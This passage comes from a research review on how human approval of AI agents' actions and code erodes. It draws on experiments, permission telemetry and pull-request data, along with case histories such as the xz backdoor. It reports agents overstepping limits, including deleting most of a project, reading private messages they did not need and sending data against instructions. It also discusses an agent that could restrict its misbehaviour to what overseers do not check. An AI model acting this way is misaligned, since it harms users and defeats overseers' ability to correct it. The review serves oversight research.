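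*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research from aviation, medicine and the military. The review explained both automation bias and complacency, a related tendency to rely on a system without monitoring it, by how people divide their attention. On this account, complacency gets worse when a system is reliable, because people have little reason to watch it, and when other tasks compete for their attention. AI tools can themselves add such a task. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help increased the workload of programmers trying to understand code, whatever their experience. It attributes this to the need to manage the assistant and check its answers while still reading the code.

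*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software made a wrong judgment 26% more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The second result is relevant to trust, but it concerns people's general attitude to AI rather than trust that an attacker has earned at an approval gate.

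Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias gave experts tasks from their own field, and where such experts did show the bias, it was much weaker. A maintainer who knows the code and cares about the project may therefore do better than the typical volunteer. But in a randomised study that *AI Consilium* (2026) cites, systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and adding visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

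### How often people catch an agent's mistakes

Four experiments from 2026 come closer to an approval gate. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues asked volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests to do things like send files and buy supplies (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*). Yan recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had people write short Python functions with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes (*Looks Fine to Me*). Kaufman and Murali tested whether programmers could judge AI-written assertions, which are statements about how code should behave (*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*).

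| Experiment | Participants | What they had to catch | Share they caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers, 12 requests each | Requests that broke the user's instructions (half of the total) | 45% with an ordinary prompt, 76% with the best display |
| Yan | 34 people who approved every action | 7 actions out of 18 that went beyond the task | 60% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with at least basic Python | Defects that passed the automatic checks | 28% in the first round, 51% in the second |
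| Kaufman and Murali | 86 Python programmers | Incorrect assertions | 49% |

Some of these misses happened because people lacked information, not because they were inattentive. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so an ordinary prompt doesn't reveal the problem. Adding the user's original instructions and a full log cut approvals of harmful requests from 55% to 33%, while the median decision time rose from 16 to 39 seconds.

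Some of the approvals in Yan's experiment may not have been mistakes either. Of the people who approved every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked it to do this, but many travellers might welcome it. Only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. More worryingly, 35% let it read private messages that it didn't need.

Yan also compared designs that asked less often, and fewer prompts did not make people more careful. People who saw all 18 actions approved 40% of those that went beyond the task. A second group, which saw only the 10 actions that an AI reviewer had passed on, approved 46%. A third group set its own rules in advance, saw about 11 prompts on average and approved 67% of the out-of-task actions it saw. These results do not fit a simple account of fatigue, but the study took only about 11 minutes, so fatigue may have had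 little time to build up. The third group is also hard to compare with the others because its members saw only the actions their own rules sent back to them, and Yan recruited some of them later without random assignment.

In one task in the Python experiment, the agent wrote a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed the defect, but running the supplied example would not. Dissanayake and colleagues had told everyone that the automatic checks covered only basic functionality, but participants still fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects.

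In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking of their own. In 23, the checking was generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to look over its work. In 35, they produced evidence that revealed the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant. Many of these reviewers checked the wrong thing rather than rubber-stamping the work. An attacker could exploit this by learning what a particular maintainer usually tests.

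Here too, more skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

People also had little sense of when they had failed. After missing a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study were about equally confident in their judgments of correct and incorrect assertions, although they accurately judged 74% of the correct ones and only 49% of the incorrect ones.

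In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each with an agent that uses a web browser. In one session, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in a shopping basket that held only two. The researchers then designed a display that helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. When people missed an error, they were more confident with it than without it that the agent was right.

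### Whether success lowers the guard

The most direct evidence on trust comes from the order of tasks in the Python experiment. Sometimes the agent first made a mistake that visibly failed the checks. People then fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 that came after one correct task in between. A single success may have been enough to restore their trust. One of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed beforehand described a similar habit of checking an AI system at first, then handing over to it once it seemed to be doing a good job.

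This evidence is suggestive but limited, because only six people contributed to the group with a correct task in between, and the tasks differed in difficulty. Across the whole experiment, a visible failure made no lasting difference, and people fixed about 40% of hidden defects whether or not they had already seen such a failure.

The rise from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second also shows that repetition doesn't always make people worse. Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. One participant, who had failed a task without realizing it, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly from then on. Gatekeepers rarely get feedback this quickly, if at all.

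Supervision can also work fairly well when the threat comes from outside the agent. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people faced websites designed to trick them, for example with a box already ticked to share their data. They did half the tasks alone and half while watching recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. When supervising, people avoided the trick more often in 10 of 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. They often did so by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected. They also reported noticing fewer tricks than when they worked alone, because they looked mainly at the parts of the page the agent was using. A harmful step that resembled the agent's usual behaviour would have given them less reason to stop the agent.

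### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Experiments lasting an hour can't show what happens to someone who approves an agent's work every day for a year. Mitchell and colleagues argue that such a person gets worse at it, and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation about industrial automation that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. In their view, AI agents make this worse because they produce more material than a person can follow, while the person must still step in at the right moment.

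They add that the process could reinforce itself. Developers often treat people's approvals as a sign that an agent has done well, and may train it on them. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make careful checking even harder. An agent that could predict what its overseer doesn't inspect could also limit its misbehaviour to those areas. That would turn ordinary fatigue into something closer to capture, although their argument for this step is theoretical.

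Some evidence suggests that skills fade with AI use. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) cites a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer alone after using an AI tool for it. In the paper's own experiment on spotting false news, 27% of participants said they had improved while their measured performance fell. Neither result concerns approval gates, but the second suggests that people may not notice their performance getting worse.

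Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The second is that better displays and explanations will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but note that explanations can be wrong or encourage too much trust, and that no display removes the fatigue of a long session. Grunde-McLaughlin's experiment supports them on this point. The third is that well-aligned AI systems will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this relies on progress nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on people's preferences can't fix poor oversight if the people giving the ratings are worn down.

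Their reply about adaptation is the least convincing of the three. Participants in the Python experiment adapted once they had feedback, and those with more experience of agents were neither better nor worse than the others at fixing hidden defects. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes research that followed chess players over time and found that whether they improved or stagnated depended on how they chose to use AI feedback. Routine approval therefore seems to risk a decline in skill without making it inevitable. Nobody appears to have followed gatekeepers long enough to estimate the size of that risk.

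### From the laboratory to the gate

The warning experiments apply best to the command prompt, where the same box may appear dozens of times a day and takes seconds to answer. They apply less well to a merge gate, because a maintainer can leave a pull request open for a week, run the code and ask questions. The prevalence effect probably applies to both. A rare flaw should be even harder to find in code than a rare knife in baggage, because a screener knows what a knife looks like and nobody has described the flaw's form to the reviewer in advance.

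Real gates differ from the experiments in other ways, some of which could lead people to catch more harmful requests and others fewer. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, note that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks. A participant in the Python experiment admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes, and a maintainer with thousands of users has more reason to be careful. But half of the requests in Hossain's experiment were harmful, and harmful requests are much rarer at a real gate. If the prevalence effect holds for agents' requests, people would miss a larger share of the harmful ones there.

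The planted errors were also chosen in advance, while a real attacker can study a gatekeeper's habits and wait for a busy week. Hossain and colleagues cite research by Li and colleagues in which people rarely noticed when someone used a compromised agent to deceive them, so deliberate deception may well be harder to catch than an accidental defect.

None of these experiments varied who was asking for approval, which is the largest gap in their evidence on slow capture. A direct test would give all reviewers the same harmful change, submitted to half of them under a stranger's name and to the rest under the name of a contributor whose good work they had been approving for weeks. If the second group approved it more often, the difference would measure the effect of the earned trust.

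## Records of how people approve agents' actions and code

The experiments used invented tasks and mostly lasted an hour or less. AI companies and GitHub hold records of real decisions, some covering millions of interactions over several months. These records show what a person decided, but seldom how closely the person looked or whether the decision was right.

### Why 93% approval proves little

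Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, but did not say how many users or prompts it counted or over what period.

The approval rate can't show whether people read the prompts. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous, and users also refuse 61 harmless ones because they want the work done differently. A careful user who stops nine of the dangerous requests approves 93.0% of the total, while a careless user who stops only one approves 93.8%.

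Figures from OpenAI suggest that dangerous requests may be about this rare. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes an illustrative 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking. The other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval, but a separate AI reviewer checked them instead and approved 713. If its judgments were roughly right, a person who read all 720 requests carefully would also have approved about 99% of them. Claude Code's users refused a larger share of requests, so many of their refusals probably reflected preference rather than danger, although the two products ask about different things.

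An approval rate also depends on which requests reach a person. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic found that a sandbox cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%. If users would have approved all the removed prompts, 16 of every 100 would remain, with 9 approved and 7 refused. The approval rate would fall from 93% to 56% even though users were no more careful.

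Saved rules also distort the approval rate. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which can do almost anything a program can. One user had permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its restrictions off. These users no longer see a prompt for such commands, so running them counts as neither an approval nor a refusal.

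### From approving to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is more informative because it relates people's behaviour to their experience. The company used a tool that keeps conversations private from its researchers to analyse interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. The comparison by experience covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

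Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking each time, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

These numbers could mean that scrutiny is eroding, and that an agent that behaved well for weeks can now do harm without asking because people no longer check each action beforehand. Anthropic favours another explanation, that experienced users monitor the agent and step in when something goes wrong instead of approving actions in advance. It adds that between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per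 session. If the agent is improving, it is reasonable for users to correct it less often.

The rise in interruptions is evidence that experienced users still monitor their agents, but weaker evidence that they would catch a harmful action. When Claude classified 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The published list of common reasons doesn't include preventing damage, though some of the corrections may have prevented it.

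Users can also interrupt more while intervening less overall, so refusals and interruptions need to be counted together. Suppose a user sees five prompts per turn (an invented figure) and refuses 7% of them. That user refuses at least once in about 30% of turns. If the same user switches to auto-approve and interrupts 9% of turns, they step in less than a third as often.

The study's design doesn't rule out other explanations. People who reach 750 sessions are unusually keen users and may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. Anthropic notes that Claude Code asked for manual approval by default at the time, so some of the change may be people adjusting the settings to suit their preferences. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. The figures also come from one company's product, used overwhelmingly for software, where people can run the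 result and see whether it works.

Anthropic found a related pattern among businesses that build their own agents on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. People were less involved where the work was hardest to check, though this doesn't necessarily reflect misplaced trust, since complex tasks have more steps to approve.

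To tell whether experienced users scrutinize an agent less or just supervise it differently, a company would have to measure what they miss. It could follow the same users from their first session and occasionally insert a harmless test request that a careful person would refuse. It would record whether the user refused the request at the prompt or interrupted the action before it finished. Users who stopped as many of these requests as they had as beginners would only have changed how they supervise, while a drop would mean their scrutiny had declined. Giving some of them an unfamiliar agent would show whether the decline came from trust in the old one, since people who were just tired of prompts would be no more careful with a new agent.

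### Damaged files and tired users

Accident reports give some idea of what happens when approval fails. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 described a demonstrated attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its work.

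They judged that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including a few of those 80, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to make a decision. For example, a request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. In another case, a user of the code editor Cursor turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

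The 80 reports don't prove that a person would have prevented the damage. If prompts are often as uninformative as in the other cases, some users would have approved the action anyway. The user was also seldom the only cause, since the model's own errors contributed to the incidents in 168 reports and weak safeguards in the surrounding software to those in 218. Nobody can calculate from these reports how much auto-approve raises the risk, because people don't post about sessions where nothing goes wrong.

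However, they do show a limit of monitoring. In 40% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user had recovered the data, some or all of it was permanently lost. Someone watching an agent can stop a bad plan halfway through, but that won't restore a deleted folder or make a leaked password secret again.

To learn why people approve agents' requests, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026, *Let the Agent Do It?*) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another said that with a deadline three hours away, they would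 read nothing, test the result and ship it.

The researchers conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure rather than growing trust, and that products shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. Software that learns from past approvals when to stop asking could grant an agent permanent permission because a tired user clicked "yes" fifty times without paying attention.

About 32% of respondents said they watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable, and 57% said they were more willing to grant a request if they trusted the tool or its vendor. An attacker who built up a good record in order to exploit it would need people to respond this way. However, these answers are self-reported, and the survey had no question about whether respondents had ever approved something harmful as a result.

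Respondents also kept some limits despite familiarity. About 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. These answers may overstate their caution, since some people in Yan's experiment let the agent read private messages. But if people do check unusual-looking requests more carefully, a patient attacker would do best with a request that looks routine.

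### Who reviews agents' pull requests

Merges leave a better public record than prompts to approve commands, because GitHub shows who reviewed a pull request and when. Much of the research uses AIDev, a collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 of them from projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. About 61% received no review, and most of the rest had only AI reviewers. People reviewed about 16% of the total.

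Much of this reflects the kind of project that uses agents. In projects that also had pull requests from people in the sample, humans reviewed 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of other people's. The reviews themselves differed more. Among the reviewed pull requests, people worked without an AI reviewer on 25% of those written by humans and 8% of those written by agents. About a quarter of their comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human work.

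Two other datasets cover only pull requests that maintainers merged. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) traced projects' histories in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), an online set of statistics on public projects, covers 230 merges from May and June 2026.

| Source | Pull requests counted | Share that no human reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | By agents, merged or not | 84% |
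| Duma and colleagues | By agents, in projects with both kinds | 70% |
| Duma and colleagues | By people, in the same projects | 69% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | By agents, merged in mid-2025 | Over 50% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | By agents, merged in early 2026 | Close to 14% |
| Amplifying | By agents, merged in May and June 2026 | 44% |

The figures differ partly because the researchers disagree about what counts as a review. When a developer asks an agent for a change and then reads it, that could be an independent check of the agent's work or an author checking their own. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests get more independent review than people's if this reading counts as independent, and less if it doesn't. In their data, the developer who asked for the change was the only person to examine 40% of agents' pull requests, while 22% of human ones had no independent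 reviewer. Amplifying counts only reviewers other than the author, so it misses any reading by developers whose agents work through their accounts.

*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) reports a similar result for 25,264 agent pull requests from 2,361 popular projects. Usually one developer reviewed the agent's work, changed it, or did both, and several people rarely oversaw it. This reliance on one person may matter more for slow capture than the exact share of unreviewed merges, because where the same person directs the agent and approves its code, nobody else is checking whether they trust it too much.

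Developers also merge agents' pull requests quickly. In Amplifying's data, the median time to merge was 11 minutes for OpenAI's Codex, 25 minutes for Claude Code and 4.3 hours for Cursor. Agarwal and colleagues found that maintainers merged agents' pull requests several times faster than people's. Eleven minutes is too short for a close reading of a large change, but the developer may have read the code before the agent opened the pull request. Elapsed time can also overstate review, since a change that waits for two days may get only two minutes of attention.

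Acceptance rates vary too widely for an average to mean much. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) started from 11,048 closed agent pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars. Maintainers had merged 61% of these pull requests. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) cites a study of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code, in which maintainers merged 84%, more than half of them without further changes.

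The choice of projects explains much of this variation. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compared pull requests that change the files used to set up servers and networks. Maintainers merged 79% of those by people, 76% of those with disclosed agent involvement and 87% of those with undisclosed agent involvement. Agents had submitted much of their undisclosed work to projects that accept nearly everything. Within the same project, and allowing for size, tool and month, undisclosed agent pull requests were 4 percentage points less likely to be merged than people's, and disclosed ones were 10 points less likely.

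The gap between disclosed and undisclosed work may exist because reviewers are stricter when they know an agent wrote the code, or because people disclose agents more often on some kinds of tasks than others. If reviewers are stricter, someone using an agent to build a reputation has a reason to hide that they use one.

A rejection doesn't always mean that someone checked the work carefully. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes research in which most rejections came from reviewers abandoning a pull request, from duplicates, and from failing builds or tests. A project could therefore reject half of its agents' work without anyone finding a subtle flaw.

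### Reviewers who approve more over time

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether individual reviewers relax over time. It covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in the first seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenth of people's reviews, the share requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

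In the same projects, approval of people's pull requests fell from 38% in January to 29% in June while approval of agents' work rose, so reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient in general. The agents' pull requests weren't getting smaller. When the researchers separated a reviewer's experience from the calendar date, experience accounted for most of the rise, which is evidence against agents having simply improved for everybody.

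Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: that the work improved and reviewers sensibly trusted it more, that reviewers approved more under pressure from a growing backlog, or that they approved by reflex. They lean towards reflex because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But people comment largely to ask for changes, so a reviewer who finds less to object to will approve more and comment less, however carefully they read. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them, in which case the work would improve with the reviewer's experience rather than with the calendar date. The researchers acknowledge that they have no measure of code quality, and without one the data can't show which explanation is right.

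A follow-up study of the same group of reviewers makes it less likely that their attention simply eroded. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) analysed the wording of about 10,000 of their comments. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but these stayed as varied, technical and constructive as before, and their average length went from 17.6 words to 17.5. If attention had faded, the comments should have become vaguer. Habituation is still possible, because a reviewer who skims nine changes and reads the tenth properly would leave the same pattern.

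Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of unreviewed merges fell over time, which they describe as opposite to this result. Both can be true, because projects may have started to require review of agents' work while their regular reviewers became readier to approve it. The 400 reviewers' records also end in July 2025, and most of the fall in unreviewed merges came after that.

### Whether a good history helps

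Researchers studied how a contributor's reputation affects the acceptance of code long before AI agents were in use. In 2014 Tsay and colleagues analysed 659,501 pull requests and found that previous interaction with a project and social ties to its maintainers raised the odds of acceptance more than including tests did. *A Preliminary Analysis on the Effects of Propensity to Trust* (2017) describes maintainers using a developer's accepted contributions and followers as clues to quality. It also reports a contrary finding, that projects treated outside contributors and core members equally.

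*Building Digital Societies as Ecosystems* (2026) studied 50,396 pull requests that developers sent to communities other than their own. Developers with a higher acceptance rate on other projects had higher odds of getting their pull requests merged, with an odds ratio of 1.96. If the rate runs from 0 to 1, this ratio compares a developer whose earlier pull requests were always accepted with one whose pull requests were always rejected. It corresponds to raising a 50% chance of a merge to 66%, or an 80% chance to 89%. The wait for a merge was also 42% shorter. Having already sent pull requests to the same project, or having permission to write to its code, also predicted acceptance.

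An attacker could build either kind of record, but these correlations don't show that maintainers check familiar people less. Good programmers get more work accepted and so acquire better records. Some people also leave after their work is rejected. Legay and Decan (2018), in *On the impact of pull request decisions on future contributions*, found in three large projects that people who kept contributing had higher acceptance rates, and that rejections led to fewer later contributions. So people with long histories are partly those whose work was acceptable from the beginning.

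The closest evidence for agents comes from *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,262 pull requests in which agents proposed changes to make software run faster. Acceptance was between 31% and 37% where the agent had little track record in the project and 70% where it had the most. It also rose from 33% to 84% with the share of other agent pull requests that the project had already merged. The type of problem and the tests and measurements that the agent supplied made no detectable difference to acceptance.

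This looks like an effect of reputation, but some projects may welcome agents regardless of their record. Such a project would merge many of an agent's changes, giving it a long record, and then merge the next one even if the record influenced nobody. Distinguishing these explanations would again require a test in which reviewers see the same change under different names.

Qi and colleagues also checked whether some of the decisions were right, which almost none of the other research does. They ran 30 of the merged fixes, of which 18 delivered the promised improvement, 3 fell short of it, and 9 made no significant difference or slowed the software down. Fourteen changed how the program behaved on inputs that no test covered. Rejections weren't reliably right either, since 6 of the 23 rejected fixes that the researchers managed to run did what the agent had claimed.

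None of these changes was an attack, but an attacker would also want reviewers to miss changes in behaviour. If reviewers checked less carefully as they came to trust the agent, faulty merges should be most common in the projects where the agent had the longest record, but thirty fixes are too few to test this.

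## Case reports of outsiders who won gatekeepers' trust

None of the changes in those records came from a known attacker. In case reports, investigators worked backwards from harm that someone did through a gate to find out how that person had won the trust to do it. Unlike merge statistics, these reports show how trust grew over months or years, but they give little evidence of how often such attempts succeed.

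### Jia Tan at XZ Utils

Lasse Collin maintained the compression tool XZ Utils as an unpaid hobby. Between 2021 and 2024, somebody using the name Jia Tan gained control of its releases and added a backdoor that let the attacker run commands on affected Linux systems without logging in. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, the programmer Russ Cox (2024) used mostly public emails and code records to reconstruct how Jia Tan gained that control.

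Jia Tan's first patch, on 29 October 2021, added a small settings file for code editors. A second, a month later, fixed an apparent problem with how the software was built. At this stage, Collin read the patches people sent to the project's mailing list and decided which to merge. Even in hindsight, the early patches seem to have been harmless, so he had nothing to catch.

By late April 2022 Collin had merged four of Jia Tan's patches but was slow to deal with others. On 22 April someone signing as Jigar Kumar complained about the delay. Over the next two months Kumar and a second account, Dennis Ens, sent at least six more messages. Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Ens said he was sorry to hear it and asked why Collin didn't pass the project on.

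Collin's judgement was the only check on a promotion. He pushed back, but he was the sole maintainer, and everyone who wrote to him seemed to want the same thing.

Kumar and Ens were probably sockpuppets, false identities posing as independent users to support Jia Tan. According to Cox, the journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses had never appeared elsewhere on the internet, even in data breaches, and they never appeared on the mailing list again. But nobody has shown who wrote the messages, and real users of free software can be just as impatient.

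It is also unclear how much the messages mattered. Cox concludes that the pressure worked. But Collin had already written on 19 May that Jia Tan was helping him in private and might get a bigger role. At that point the timeline shows only one complaint from Kumar and one question from Ens. An overstretched maintainer might well have promoted a capable volunteer anyway, and the pressure may only have sped up the decision.

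Collin gave Jia Tan power in stages. In June 2022 he called Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer". In October he added Jia Tan's account to the project's GitHub organisation, and in November he listed Jia Tan as a contact alongside himself. By 30 December Jia Tan could merge changes directly. Starting small failed as a check because Jia Tan used each new power well, as the enemy in Sobel's model does while there is more to gain later.

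Until early 2023 Collin still built the releases, so no merged change was released without him. He published his last release in January, and Jia Tan's first followed on 18 March. From then on Jia Tan could both approve a change and release it. On 20 March, as an honest new maintainer might have done, Jia Tan arranged to receive the bug reports on xz from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically tests open-source software.

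In June 2023 a newcomer, Hans Jansen, sent two patches that made a calculation faster. Collin, an honest maintainer, reworked the final version himself before Jia Tan merged it. The backdoor later depended on this change, but Collin's close review didn't help because the code was harmless until somebody added the rest. Cox accepts that the patches could have been an innocent improvement. The main reason to doubt this is that Jansen has no other presence online and came back in 2024 to promote the backdoored version.

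Jia Tan merged the backdoor on 23 February 2024 and published it the next day in version 5.6.0. Neither step needed anyone else's approval. Even a second reviewer might not have stopped it. On 28 February, a change containing a small typo disabled a separate safety feature, and the project's records list Collin as the committer. Cox thinks Collin probably missed the typo, though Jia Tan may have forged his name.

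The next gatekeepers were the people who package software for Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora. Debian accepted the new version into its development branch within two days, and Jia Tan emailed a Fedora packager to get it into Fedora 40. On 4 March, the packagers' automatic tools for finding memory errors began to report a problem caused by the backdoor. The packagers relied on Jia Tan to explain the problem, but Jia Tan was the attacker and responded with a supposed fix that misled people about the cause, then released a repaired backdoor on 9 March.

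Jia Tan's standing kept rising until the end. On 20 March Collin proposed adding Jia Tan as a maintainer of the xz code inside the Linux kernel, apparently in good faith. Five days later Jansen asked Debian to adopt the repaired version, 5.6.1, and more accounts with no other trace online supported the request. Debian adopted it on 27 March.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the xz backdoor by chance while investigating unusually slow logins on a test machine. He reported it privately on 28 March and publicly the next day. By then it had reached development and test versions of Debian and Fedora, which exist partly to expose faults before most people install the software. The delay before wider release limited the damage, although it was meant to catch accidents rather than a dishonest maintainer.

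Another coincidence may have helped expose the backdoor. On 29 February a developer proposed a change to a different program that would have cut the link the backdoor relied on. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculated that Jia Tan knew the change was coming and rushed. A couple of weeks after the discovery, nobody knew who was behind the name Jia Tan, though Fortune (2024) said a state had probably sponsored the operation.

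### A package its author no longer wanted

The attacker in the 2018 event-stream case needed much less patience. event-stream was a popular JavaScript package on npm. Its author, Dominic Tarr, gave a volunteer the right to publish it, and the volunteer added code to steal cryptocurrency.

Here too the check was one person's judgement, and Tarr had little reason to exercise it carefully. In *statement on event-stream compromise* (dominictarr, 2018), he explained that he had created the package for fun, no longer used it and got nothing from maintaining it. He thought the volunteer wanted to help. Tarr had shared publishing rights before, as many npm authors did, and considered this a good custom that had worked well "before bitcoin got popular".

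This is a debatable example of slow capture because the attacker did little to earn trust. Collin had known Jia Tan's work for over a year when he granted access, whereas people asked Tarr why he had handed a popular package to a stranger. A gatekeeper who wants to give up the job needs little persuading. Tarr proposed that companies pay maintainers and that users share the work, and both remedies would have changed his own situation more than the attacker's.

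### The emails to the OpenJS Foundation

In April 2024, less than three weeks after Freund's warning, two open-source foundations described a failed attempt. According to Ginn and Arasaratnam (2024), in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering*, the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts widely used JavaScript projects, received a series of similar emails under different names. The emails urged it to update a popular project to fix critical vulnerabilities, without saying what these were. The sender or senders also asked to become maintainers, although they had done little work on the project. The foundation gave them no access. It noticed a similar pattern at two other JavaScript projects that it doesn't host, and reported this to the US government's cybersecurity agency.

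A council that oversees several projects served as the check, and the project had written security policies, so the decision didn't fall to one exhausted volunteer. But the attempt was crude, because whoever wrote the emails asked for power before earning any trust, and Jia Tan had just been in the news. The foundations also didn't establish that the writers meant harm. The case is weak evidence that a council would withstand someone who first did two years of good work.

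The alert's warning signs include strangers who endorse each other, friendly but persistent pressure, and false urgency. The alert also advises maintainers to notice when an exchange makes them feel inadequate. At xz, most of these signs would have pointed to Kumar and Ens. They fit Jia Tan's visible behaviour in 2022 less well, since it consisted mostly of sending useful patches. The list might have made Collin suspicious of the pressure but not of the volunteer who benefited from it. Ginn and Arasaratnam acknowledge that standard security practices won't stop a persistent attack of this kind.

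They also suggest that projects regularly review who their maintainers are and ask whether anyone has met them at meetings or events. The people who deceived Drift Protocol two years later would have passed that test.

### Six months with Drift Protocol

Drift is a cryptocurrency exchange on Solana, a blockchain (a shared public ledger of transactions). Its most powerful functions, such as changing who administers the exchange or raising withdrawal limits, required multi-signature approval, meaning that a set number of named people each had to sign. Its Security Council had five members, and by the time of the theft any two could give that approval. On 1 April 2026, attackers used two members' approvals to take control and stole about $285 million. The company later put the loss at $295 million.

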